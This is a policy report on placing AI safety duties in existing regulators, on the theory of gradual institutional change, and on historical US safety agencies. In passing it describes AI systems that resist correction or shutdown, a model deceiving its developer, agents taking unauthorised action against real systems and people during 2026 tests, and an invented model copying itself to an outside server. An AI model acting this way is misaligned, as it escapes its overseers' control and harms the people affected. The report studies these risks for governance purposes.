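# How AI safety rules are added to existing regulatory institutions, and what happens to their purpose

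## What "AI safety" can mean, and how to detect a change of purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is a field of research, and since about 2023 also of government policy, that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Governments have created few new regulators for it. They have mostly given the work to bodies set up for other purposes, such as product inspectors, internet censors, standards laboratories, emergency managers and bank supervisors. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined places that host no leading AI developer and found that most of the bodies governing the technology had mandates older than the technology.

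A host agency is an existing body or law that takes on a new AI duty. Hosts bring their own habits, so a duty that legislators wrote to address one danger may end up serving another aim. Detecting this change requires knowing the duty's original purpose, which is hard to establish for AI safety because people who use the phrase have never agreed on what it covers.

### Frontier models and their risks

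General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Frontier models are the most capable of these, and officials have defined them in two ways. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introductory paper the UK government published before it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, used a relative definition, models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". California's legislators chose a fixed number in 2025, defining a frontier model in law as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

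Both ways of drawing the line have drawbacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as complaining that "frontier" is a moving target which leaves existing models outside regulation. A fixed number does not move, but it measures the effort put into training, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

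Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage from AI. Its two routes are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use a model to do harm they could not otherwise have done, such as making a biological weapon. Loss of control, as Schwab and colleagues define it, covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down. Some writers refer instead to existential risk, the narrower class of risks that threaten humanity's survival or its power over its own future.

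Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. It arises because developers often train a system to score well on a measure that can differ from what they want. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a boat-racing program that learned to keep circling and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

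*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), summarises the argument that something similar could end in catastrophe. As systems become more capable, they take longer sequences of actions without supervision, and their goals may conflict with human interests. Since resources help with almost any goal, such systems would tend to gather them in ways that harm people. Each step is open to dispute, but small failures of this general kind are now on record. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests, though the agents did not escape human control. The institute alone counted nineteen such events across ten runs.

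### What a regulatory regime consists of

A rule against some danger does little by itself. Its effect depends on the regulatory regime around it: the goals officials work toward, the staff, the triggers that make a legal duty apply, and the habits of enforcement. A product inspectorate, for example, aims to keep dangerous goods off the shelves. Its staff know about electrical faults, it acts once a product goes on sale, and it usually orders a recall or a fine. If legislators give it a duty concerning a model that might deceive its own developer, every one of these fits badly, however well the duty is written. In *Policy Regime Perspectives*, the political scientists May and Jochim make the general point that much depends, after enactment, on how officials advance the ideas behind a policy, whether institutional arrangements hold it together, and whether the interests concerned support it.

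The trigger for reporting an incident determines what an agency treats as a safety matter. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a serious AI incident as one that causes death, serious injury to health, violations of human rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. Near misses do not count, so an agency that relies on this definition will hear about a model evading its controls only after the evasion has caused such harm. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), California's 2025 law counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if it happens outside testing and materially raises catastrophic risk. Under that trigger, officials can learn of the problem before any damage occurs.

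### Several meanings before 2023

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the catastrophic meaning of AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more capable than people. In 2016 researchers turned such worries into a technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision of work that people struggle to check, safe exploration, and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The scope had already widened beyond catastrophe, since a cleaning robot can have most of these problems.

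Engineers used "safety" in an older sense. The international standard that Singhal cites defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, as judged by society's current values. A third group studied bias, privacy and surveillance, usually calling this work ethics or fairness. By 2022 their concerns had entered American policy under the word "safe". The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and bias within its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems" (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*).

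Engineers commonly use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for defending against deliberate attacks by adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) keeps this distinction and treats misaligned systems as a safety problem, even where the harm could be existential. The distinction can be lost in translation, since Chinese has one word for both.

In 2023, the UK government wrote that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and was best understood as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. It then limited the summit to misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes and to each country's domestic policy.

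### Seven purposes, and what Bletchley's signatories named

Seven purposes cover most of what governments have since pursued under the heading of AI safety. The table lists them alongside the text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the summit.

| Purpose | What officials try to prevent or promote | Bletchley wording |
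|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People using AI to cause mass harm, above all by biological, chemical or cyber attack | "intentional misuse", with special concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Loss of control and misalignment | Systems that pursue unintended aims, or that people cannot correct or shut down | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| National security | Threats to the state from rival governments, spies and terrorists | None |
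| Ordinary product harm | Injury or loss from a faulty system, such as a wrong diagnosis | Only in general terms: "significant risks" in daily life, including health and transport |
| Content and child protection | Deceptive, illegal or obscene output, and harm to minors | "deceptive content" and disinformation; nothing on children |
| Rights and discrimination | Bias, unfair decisions, loss of privacy | Human rights, fairness, "bias mitigation", privacy |
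| Industrial promotion | Growth of AI firms and wider use of AI | "inclusive economic growth" and a "pro-innovation" approach |

The categories partly overlap. A terrorist's biological weapon belongs to both the first and the third, though officials look at the scale of the harm in the first and the threat to the state in the third. Industrial espionage belongs only to the third, and it was probably left out of the declaration deliberately, since China signed. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the summit discussed cyberattacks only by non-state actors, while policymakers in Washington worried mainly about China.

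The signatories called the whole range of issues, from fairness to deceptive content, "critically important", but they attached "particular safety risks" to frontier models and spoke of potentially catastrophic harm only there. More important for host agencies, the signatories agreed to act through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", and they left each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and "applicable legal frameworks". A government could therefore endorse the declaration and assign the work to almost any body it liked.

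On the summit's first day, US vice president Kamala Harris offered a rival definition in a speech at the American embassy in London (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-made biological weapons might threaten humanity, but asked whether, when a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, that is not also "existential for him". AI safety, she argued, must address "the full spectrum of AI risk". She announced the United States AI Safety Institute in the same speech, so the institute started with this broad meaning of safety.

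### The dispute over scope

Yudkowsky thinks the broad meaning is a mistake. He told the journalist Reed Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending algorithms fair are different problems and need different names. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) adds that if the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions, it would have no time to do any of these things well. The article also argues that quarrels over the politics of chatbots would draw in the people trying to prevent biological weapons. One participant in a White House advisory meeting feared that conservatives would come to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI".

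Others want present harms and rights at the centre. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both current and potential dangers. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Bill of Rights blueprint, also told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British had tried to narrow it. The record only partly supports this. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the use of "AI safety" to refer to catastrophic risks is as old as the phrase itself, and the British institute's founding paper was much broader in scope than the summit.

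Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor a broad definition, for reasons that do not depend on history. They think a definition should explain what unites the work people already call AI safety and should help to reduce harm. A definition limited to catastrophe pushes bias and privacy to the margins, and one limited to safety engineering excludes the theoretical work on misalignment that started the field. They would therefore count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects which experts governments listen to. Their definition seems right for research, but it is less helpful to a small agency that must still choose its priorities. Their advice to take each effort on its merits also assumes that somebody can compare an uncertain catastrophe with an injustice that happens every day.

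Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar emphasis from a factual claim. They expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, and they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research could find out. They argue that an organisation gives a system power over important decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be given that power. If they are right, entrenched bias, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power matter much more than a machine takeover.

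The weak point is a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage, because they can examine the system from inside. The agents' conduct in July 2026 only partly supports this view. The trouble surfaced during testing, as their argument would predict, but it reached real systems and people, so testing is not itself safe. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economics but rejects their view of the risks. They reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that limits on releasing models gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models follow close behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen cyber defences and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which help whatever the source of an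 attack.

This dispute is partly about who should do the work. Defences of that sort depend on many ordinary agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors already have regulators whose rules apply with or without AI. On their view, existing agencies are the natural place for AI duties. Someone who mainly fears an uncontrollable system has reason to want central control over the models, which few existing bodies were designed to provide. The two programmes can also undermine each other, because wide access to models spreads power but makes containment harder, while tight control concentrates power.

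### Detecting a purpose shift

Purpose shift occurs when a safety body's work moves away from the aim its founders gave it. Claims that this has happened are hard to check. *From metaphors to measures* (Rocco and Thurston, 2013) found that scholars of gradual institutional change had no clear empirical indicators for telling its forms apart. Beland and Powell, writing on social policy, note that there is no generally accepted way to measure policy change. Claims of purpose shift therefore need an explicit test, even a rough one.

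Detecting a change of purpose starts with a baseline, the aim on record when the body began its work or when legislators adopted the duty. When an existing agency takes on a new duty, the baseline is what legislators wanted the duty to achieve, which may differ from what the agency was already doing. If a law's drafters thought only about faulty products, a lack of attention to catastrophe under that law is not a change of purpose.

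The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities useful to malicious actors, effects on society (including privacy, bias and discrimination), the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. It also put "both AI safety and security" in scope and stated that the institute was not a regulator. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Singhal reads the new name as an explicit move from safety to security, but the name alone is not enough evidence for that, because security had been in the institute's remit from the start.

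After the baseline, the test requires a change in at least one of mandate, budget, staff, published work or enforcement. A mandate changes when someone with authority adds or removes a purpose. A budget change counts only if money moves from one purpose to another, since a general cut weakens a body without redirecting it. Staff changes are often more informative, because an agency that replaces alignment researchers with fraud investigators will soon do different work, even if its mission statement stays the same. Published work shows what officials chose to test and report. Enforcement shows which cases they thought worth pursuing, but it can't be used to assess a body without enforcement powers.

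This report uses several indicators because each can reveal different aspects of a change. *Regulation and its metrics* (2025) found this when it applied three measuring frameworks to the EU's rules for credit rating agencies. Where the indicators disagree, money, people and cases deserve more weight than words because they are harder to change.

A mandate that was broad from the start does not count as a change of purpose. If officials with seven purposes on paper spend their first year on two of them, they have set priorities. Their purpose changes only if they drop work they had been doing. The change can also be toward catastrophic risk, since an office that legislators set up to police deepfakes could come to spend its time on loss of control over AI. If an agency has opened no cases, hired nobody and published nothing, the test gives no result, and its inaction should not be counted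 as a change of purpose.

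## The theory of gradual institutional change, 2003–2016

The best-known explanation of why a safety body's work moves away from its founding aim comes from a group of political scientists around Kathleen Thelen, who study how institutions change while appearing to stay the same. They define an institution as a lasting set of rules, norms or procedures that shapes behaviour and that nobody can change easily or at once, such as a statute, a pension scheme or an inspectorate.

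### The belief that only crises change institutions

Until the early 2000s, most scholars in the field thought that institutions stayed stable for long periods and changed only in short crises set off by outside shocks, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. On this view, a war or a crash gives reformers room to build something new, which becomes hard to undo once people adapt to it. Public pensions are a standard example, because they create a large group of pensioners who resist cuts.

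Thelen, in *Comment les institutions évoluent*, the French translation of a chapter she published in English in 2003, objected that institutions often survive crises and change considerably between them. Her main example was the German system for training skilled workers. In 1897 an authoritarian government passed a law to strengthen independent craftsmen, whom it saw as a defence against the radical labour movement. The law gave craftsmen's associations control over apprenticeships, and the Social Democrats opposed it. Large engineering and metalworking firms, which the law left out, then built their own training system, and the interaction between the two systems pushed German training toward uniform national standards. Meanwhile, many workers with craft certificates joined the unions, and union leaders came to want a share in running the system. They fully obtained it only after the Second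 World War.

So a law against organised labour ended up supporting a famous partnership between unions and employers. Its core had survived two lost wars and fascism, shocks that would have been expected to destroy it. Thelen called what the firms did layering, a term from Eric Schickler's work on the United States Congress, and called what the unions did conversion.

She also conceded in a footnote that institutions can change by atrophy or slippage. Jacob Hacker focused on that possibility in a 2005 study of American welfare policy, which described how opponents of a programme can weaken it by refusing to update it. His study appeared in a volume that Thelen edited with Wolfgang Streeck, and the two editors gave a general explanation for such changes. Rule-makers cannot foresee every situation or control how others carry out their rules, so a gap always opens between a rule and its application.

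In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the opening chapter of a 2010 book, Mahoney and Thelen tried to move from classifying such changes to predicting them. They begin with the British House of Lords, a hereditary chamber that the Labour Party originally wanted to abolish but never did. Instead, governments of three different parties in turn trimmed its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most hereditary members around 2000, and the chamber unexpectedly became a defender of civil liberties.

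### Four modes of change

Mahoney and Thelen separate four modes by asking what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones.

| Mode | Removal of old rules | Neglect of old rules | New effect or use of old rules | Introduction of new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

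The dashes mark questions that do not arise once the old rules have gone. In both drift and conversion, the text of a rule stays the same while its results change. Drift happens when nobody acts, as in Japan, where the governing party left parliamentary seats where they were while voters moved to the cities, which increased the weight of the voters who stayed behind. Conversion requires somebody to put an ambiguous rule to a new use.

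The chapter defines layering as adding new rules that change how the original ones structure behaviour, but its table has "No" for layering in the column for changes in the old rules' effect. The table probably describes the moment when the new rules are added, and the definition what follows, but a reader who relied on the table alone would conclude that layering leaves the old rules' effect unchanged.

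An invented example shows how the modes apply to a single duty. Suppose that since the 1990s a country's law has required manufacturers to report any "serious incident" involving a product to the product inspectorate within ten days. The drafters had in mind accidents such as exploding kettles. A developer then discovers that one of its AI models has copied itself to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, and ministers wonder who should be told about such events.

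- Displacement: parliament repeals the reporting law and passes another, which sets up an incident board for every technology and covers near misses. Kettle makers now report to the board as well.
- Layering: parliament leaves the old article alone and adds a second one, which obliges AI developers to tell the inspectorate whenever a model escapes their control. The inspectors have never handled such a report. They may well sort the new ones by the question they know, which is whether anyone got hurt.
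- Conversion: parliament does nothing. The chief inspector publishes guidance stating that a model is a product and its escape a serious incident, and from then on developers must report. A successor could withdraw the guidance in an afternoon.
- Drift: nobody does anything. Over ten years software takes over the work of thermostats, locks and cars, and firms deliver it online, while the inspectorate goes on counting goods from shops. The article reads as it always did but now catches a small share of serious incidents. Firms that like this result need only block an amendment.

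### Predicting the mode

To predict which mode will occur, Mahoney and Thelen adapted a two-variable scheme of Hacker's. Veto possibilities are strong when defenders of the existing rules can block change, either because one of them is very powerful or because a proposal must pass many points where someone can stop it. Discretion is high when the people who interpret and enforce a rule have a lot of freedom. For example, a rule that unemployed people must be "actively seeking work" leaves much to the judgement of individual officials. Each combination favours one mode and one kind of change agent, the chapter's term for a person who brings change about.

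| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering, by subversives | Drift, by parasitic symbionts |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement, by insurrectionaries | Conversion, by opportunists |

Where vetoes are strong, reformers cannot assemble a coalition to repeal the old rules, and defenders will also contest any new reading of them. Reformers can still add something new alongside them, as European conservatives did when they failed to dismantle public pensions and promoted voluntary private ones. Defenders may be equally unable to stop drift, because preventing it requires actively updating the rules, and a veto can only block changes. Where vetoes are weak, the kind of change depends on how precise the rule is. Opponents must replace a precise rule because it leaves no room for reinterpretation, but they can keep the words of a vague one and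 change the practice, which is easier.

The four agents differ in whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they obey its rules. Insurrectionaries neither want to preserve it nor obey its rules. Subversives want the institution gone but obey its rules while they wait. Under Brazil's military government, for example, health reformers worked inside the existing system and built up municipal services on quite different principles. Those services became the basis of universal care once democracy returned. Parasitic symbionts need the institution and damage it anyway. In Kenya, politicians let swindlers sell forged land documents. The forgeries had value only because people trusted real documents, and the sales wore that trust away.

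Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers. French employers did this after 1981, when a Socialist government passed laws to strengthen unions in the workplace. The employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions. Mahoney and Thelen also describe a benign kind of symbiont, which they call mutualistic, who bends the letter of a rule to serve its spirit. None of these people has to intend the final result, since change can be a by-product of a struggle over something else.

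### Two conversions with different results

The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) began with a mainly religious mission. As society grew more secular, new leaders came to power within the association and gradually turned it into a broad community organisation, without needing to abolish it or found a rival. Mahoney and Thelen take the case from a 1963 study by Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton, *From Evangelism to General Service*. Secularisation alone would probably have left a shrinking religious club, so the arrival of leaders with other aims seems to have mattered as much as the social change.

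The United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed in nearly the opposite way. Congress created it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in a provision so contested that it nearly failed. The version that passed was a compromise and more or less deliberately weak. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. The provision grew into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world, meaning rules that require or encourage active steps to open jobs to groups that employers had excluded. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on Robert Lieberman's research, use the case to show that enforcers can expand a rule as easily as they can neglect it.

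This is conversion by the chapter's definitions, because the officials and judges put an existing text to stronger use. The purpose was still equal opportunity, but it became more demanding than the lawmakers who wrote the compromise had allowed. A duty can therefore survive being given to an unsuitable institution with a weak mandate.

The case also fits the prediction table poorly. Opponents in Congress had strong vetoes and had just used them. Combined with high discretion, those vetoes should have produced drift. The most likely explanation is that opponents could veto the wording of the Act but not the lawsuits that followed. Mahoney and Thelen allow that an actor can be powerful over one institution and weak over another. Hacker, Paul Pierson and Thelen later went further and argued, according to a 2016 article by Giovanni Capoccia, that a blocked legislature makes courts and agencies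 more attractive to the losing side. It therefore seems better to count vetoes over a rule's text separately from vetoes over its use.

### Critics and replies

Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann, in *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, reviewed the literature from 2005 to 2015 and found three complaints made about the theory since its early days: its concepts are unclear, its model of agency is too static, and it has little analytical power.

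The complaint about concepts is well founded. Van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, traced the word "layering" through sixty years of use and found that its meaning had changed incrementally. Scholars can also fit other theories to the same facts. Van der Heijden (2013), in *Different but equally plausible narrative*, told the history of one policy through three theories of change to show what a single theory can miss. A case that looks like layering is therefore weak evidence for the theory, because a scholar with different categories may classify it as something else.

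Rocco and Thurston tried to solve the problem of measurement by proposing observable signs for several of the modes and checking them against published research in political economy. This helps, but checking the signs against cases that other scholars have already classified shows mainly that the signs agree with those scholars' judgement.

Capoccia made the most searching criticism in *When do institutions "bite"?* (2016). He accepts that gradual change is everywhere, but worries that Thelen and her colleagues treat institutions as so malleable that only political struggle explains outcomes. When the written rules stay the same, they tend to look for drift or conversion, which leaves little room for the possibility that a rule is still working as intended. He adds that discretion is hard to measure unless the rule sets an exact number. A scholar who already knows that an official reinterpreted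 a rule will be inclined to say it allowed a lot of discretion.

Capoccia identifies two ways in which existing institutions resist change. In the first, many connected laws share a category. Since 1949, for example, West German and then German law on parties, speech, assembly and public employment has distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatens the democratic order. In 2001 the federal government asked the Constitutional Court to ban a far-right party, but the attempt collapsed because the party had many police informants among its members. Judges and officials still kept reading the rules in much the same way, because following an established category protects their reputations.

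The other tactic is control over timing. When scandals over executive pay broke out in France in the 2000s, politicians demanded tighter rules and then repeatedly handed the question to industry committees. Public attention faded, and only limited laws passed. Two imposed mild transparency requirements, and a third restricted executives' benefits only at companies that had received public money. The tactic works best on technical subjects, where voters rarely stay interested and legislators defer to experts, so it is worth watching for in AI regulation.

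Mahoney and Thelen had answered part of Capoccia's argument before he made it. They held that stability takes work, because those who benefit from an arrangement must keep mobilising support for it, but they had not specified when that work succeeds. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) partly filled this gap by naming three conditions that favour drift: a rule's effects depend heavily on its surroundings, its design does not encourage updating, and opponents can easily block an update. The American minimum wage meets all three, as rising prices erode its value whenever Congress fails to raise it. The paper's example of conversion is the Sherman Act of 1890. Congress passed it to break up business trusts, but companies persuaded federal courts to apply it to labour unions.

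These refinements are not a full answer. The four modes are useful for describing what happened to a rule, and the prediction table offers hypotheses that a case can contradict. A fair test requires judging vetoes and discretion from the law and politics as they stood beforehand. Scale is another uncertainty. *Gradual institutional change*, a 2013 post on the Understanding Society blog, notes that the 2010 book deals with large institutions such as US Social Security and the Suharto regime in Indonesia, and raises the question of whether the same dynamics would appear in a single state department. Several AI safety duties belong to offices smaller than a state department.

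### Expectations for AI safety duties

Layering should be the usual mode where many parties must agree and the existing rules are detailed. The clearest test is European product-safety law, and another is the frontier-model duties that American states have assigned to emergency and financial offices. Conversion should appear where an official holds a broadly worded law and nobody can quickly block a new interpretation of it, as with Italy's data-protection law or the US Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant for military supply. China is a harder test. Its internet regulator has wide powers and few outsiders can block it, so the table predicts conversion. If Chinese officials have mainly proceeded through layering, by writing new rules beside the old ones, the table is wrong there.

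Drift requires only that a rule become outdated. A threshold such as California's 10²⁶ training operations can weaken without being changed, as a fixed minimum wage does when prices rise. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the threshold will cover fewer of the models that worried legislators, and anyone content with that outcome need only block a revision.

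Mahoney and Thelen make no explicit prediction about reversal, but their examples support one. Workplace safety in the United States has varied widely from one president to the next under the same laws, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced them. The clause of the Constitution on interstate commerce supported civil rights laws in the 1960s, and from the 1990s a more conservative Supreme Court used it to limit what Congress may regulate. Because a conversion has no text of its own to protect it, AI duties that rest on an official's reading of an older law should be the easiest to reverse. Safety institutes that ministers created without legislation are nearly as exposed. A duty that legislators layered onto existing law is safer because the vetoes that protected the old rules now protect it too, though it can still lose its force if officials stop enforcing it. The main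 exception to the fragility of conversions is a reading that courts have endorsed, which is harder for the next official to drop because judges like to follow precedent, which saves them work and supports their legitimacy.

The theory is least developed on the question of most interest for AI safety, which is how an existing institution changes a duty added to it. Mahoney and Thelen mostly ask how a new layer changes the old institution. Hall's *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, the closing chapter of the same book, suggests why legislators add a duty about catastrophic risk to an existing institution. The effects of a new institution are hard to foresee, and pensions policymakers preferred reforms that resembled schemes they already knew. Capoccia's argument about shared categories suggests how officials may then interpret the duty. If all of an inspectorate's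 law treats safety as the absence of injury, its officials have good reason to read a duty about loss of control in the same way. A duty with its own definitions, trigger and specialist staff should keep its purpose better than one that borrows all three from the existing institution.

The employment commission also had the advantage that organised groups outside it wanted the law enforced and brought it cases. People who had lost jobs to discrimination could name the harm and the employer. Few people can yet do the same when a model has deceived its developer, so an agency with a duty to address such deception may hear mostly from the companies it oversees.

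## What became of earlier safety duties inside existing agencies, 1946–2012

Long before AI, governments gave safety duties to agencies with other work, and three American cases are well documented. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the nuclear technology it regulated. The agencies that formed the Department of Homeland Security took on counter-terrorism while keeping their older duties. The Minerals Management Service collected money from the oil companies whose rigs it inspected. Politicians broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service on the theory that safety suffers when an agency also has a competing aim, but the evidence for that theory is mixed.

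### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1974

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic programme from the army. In 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors and made the same five commissioners responsible for encouraging those companies, licensing their plants and protecting the public. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly alleged that the safety programme was too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. As Carrigan (2012) recounts in *Structured to Fail*, Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave oversight of the industry to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the expansion of nuclear power to a separate research administration.

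Japan later followed the same course. Its nuclear inspectorate was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the meltdown at Fukushima in March 2011, critics blamed that arrangement for lax inspection. Within five months the government announced that a new regulator would answer to the environment ministry, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012.

Both splits show what politicians believed had caused the trouble, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of safety before and after. In the American case, even that comparison would be hard to interpret. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at a US commercial reactor, happened in 1979, four years after the new regulator opened. Separation had removed one motive for leniency, but the new commission inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and depended on the same industry for information.

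### Why a second aim might suffer

The usual explanation is that officials favor work their superiors can see and reward. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that when progress on one goal impedes another, neglecting one of them may be the only option. The legal scholar Eric Biber added in 2009 that the neglected goal tends to be hard to measure and to conflict with the agency's main business. Atomic officials could count the reactors that utilities had ordered but not the meltdowns that inspectors had prevented, and a safety ruling that held up a plant had an obvious cost.

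A different explanation, which goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in the 1960s, is that an organisation's founding continues to shape it. Managers hire people suited to the original task, and those people interpret new work in terms of that task. The US Social Security Administration, for example, ran smoothly while it paid pensions. When it also had to judge disability claims, its staff came into conflict with clients who had once supported them, and the strain nearly tore the agency apart, according to research cited in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018).

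Wilson and Biber's account predicts that a countable new task will push out an older one, while the founding account predicts that the older one will survive.

### Homeland Security and the Coast Guard, 2002–2007

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 merged 22 agencies into one department with almost 250,000 employees. The agencies included the Customs Service, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Coast Guard, which rescued people at sea and enforced rules on fishing, ship safety and pollution. Lawyers call such older duties "legacy mandates".

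President George W. Bush first opposed the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security, then proposed a far larger department than any other plan did and promised that it would need no extra money. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that these choices make little sense as security policy alone. Agencies with new tasks and no new money had to take resources from their earlier duties, and Cohen and colleagues think the administration welcomed this because it weakened domestic regulation without a public fight. They leave open how far officials planned it. They also conclude that the merger harmed even the legal duties that plainly served security.

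The best numbers come from the Coast Guard. In the two years before the September 2001 attacks, its crews and craft spent on average 62% of their hours on work other than homeland security. Cuéllar (2007) reports in *Running Aground* that by early 2003, hours spent on marine safety had fallen by 43% from pre-attack levels and hours spent on environmental protection by 64%. Spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six Clinton years, and about two a year inside the new Department of Homeland Security.

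Legislators had foreseen this. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department, and Congress wrote protections for the Coast Guard's older functions into the Act. But the Act still let the secretary redirect the agency's work. The administration gave the department special offices for narcotics enforcement and privacy but none for safety or the environment, so no senior official had the job of defending those duties.

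By the test set out in the opening section, this was a purpose shift, since money and working hours moved from one aim to another while the mandate stayed in the statute. The merger cannot have started it, because most of the drop in hours came before the Coast Guard moved in March 2003. Crews were already escorting ships into port by then. The merger probably made the change harder to reverse. The figures also measure effort rather than results. Coast Guard officials later claimed relative success against their performance goals, but Cuéllar replies that some of those goals were poor measures. The one for fisheries counted compliance only on boats that crews had boarded. His criticism is fair, but it does not establish that more people died or more oil spilled.

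In this case the new duty displaced the older ones, contrary to what the founding account would predict. It had the backing of a president, a cabinet secretary and a frightened public. There is no reason to expect the same outcome for an AI duty added to an old agency without similar backing.

This kind of neglect can also happen without a merger. From the 1970s on, legislators hostile to the federal firearms bureau pressed it to investigate more gun crimes without giving it matching resources. The number of licensed gun dealers grew from about 152,000 in 1973 to 251,000 in 1994, while the number of inspectors fell from 826 to 800. Inspectors checked 54.7% of dealers in 1969 and 4.8% in 1998. Inspections could decline without any change to the licensing law, as in the examples of drift in the previous section. Moving a duty to another agency can also rescue it. Franklin Roosevelt moved the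 Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health was among the lowest priorities.

### The Minerals Management Service, 1982–2011

The service was created to fix earlier failures. From 1926 the US Geological Survey, a scientific body, supervised oil leases on federal land and collected the royalties. It collected them so badly that by the early 1980s the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it. Collecting money is among the easiest tasks to measure, so the Survey's neglect of it fits the founding explanation well but Wilson and Biber's poorly. Offshore, a separate land bureau sold the leases and the Survey supervised them afterwards, which led to disputes and backlogs.

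In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt gave royalty collection and all offshore leasing and safety regulation to a new Minerals Management Service. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the service because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it, one for revenue, one for leasing and development, and one for safety enforcement.

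Plenty of evidence supported the charge that the service had grown too close to the industry. Government investigators had found that nine employees connected with a royalty programme accepted meals, trips and other gifts from companies. Staff in a district office that oversaw Gulf drilling had gone on hunting and fishing trips with operators. One employee said that the inspectors and the oil workers "grew up in the same towns".

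Carrigan examined whether combining the functions was to blame and found little sign that revenue collection had corrupted safety work. The royalty staff worked mainly near Denver and the drilling staff mainly around the Gulf, in different professions and on computer systems that were only partly linked. If officials had been sacrificing safety to revenue, they should have been good at collecting revenue, but between 1986 and 2009 congressional auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about royalty collection and seven mainly about offshore management. The divisions also competed for money. The offshore budget fell by 38% in the fifteen years to 1997, while the royalty staff grew from 466 to 691.

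Critics had also pointed to a rule that let the offshore division keep some of the rent companies paid on leases not yet producing oil. Congress fixed the amount in advance. If the rule affected inspectors' incentives at all, it gave them a reason to delay drilling.

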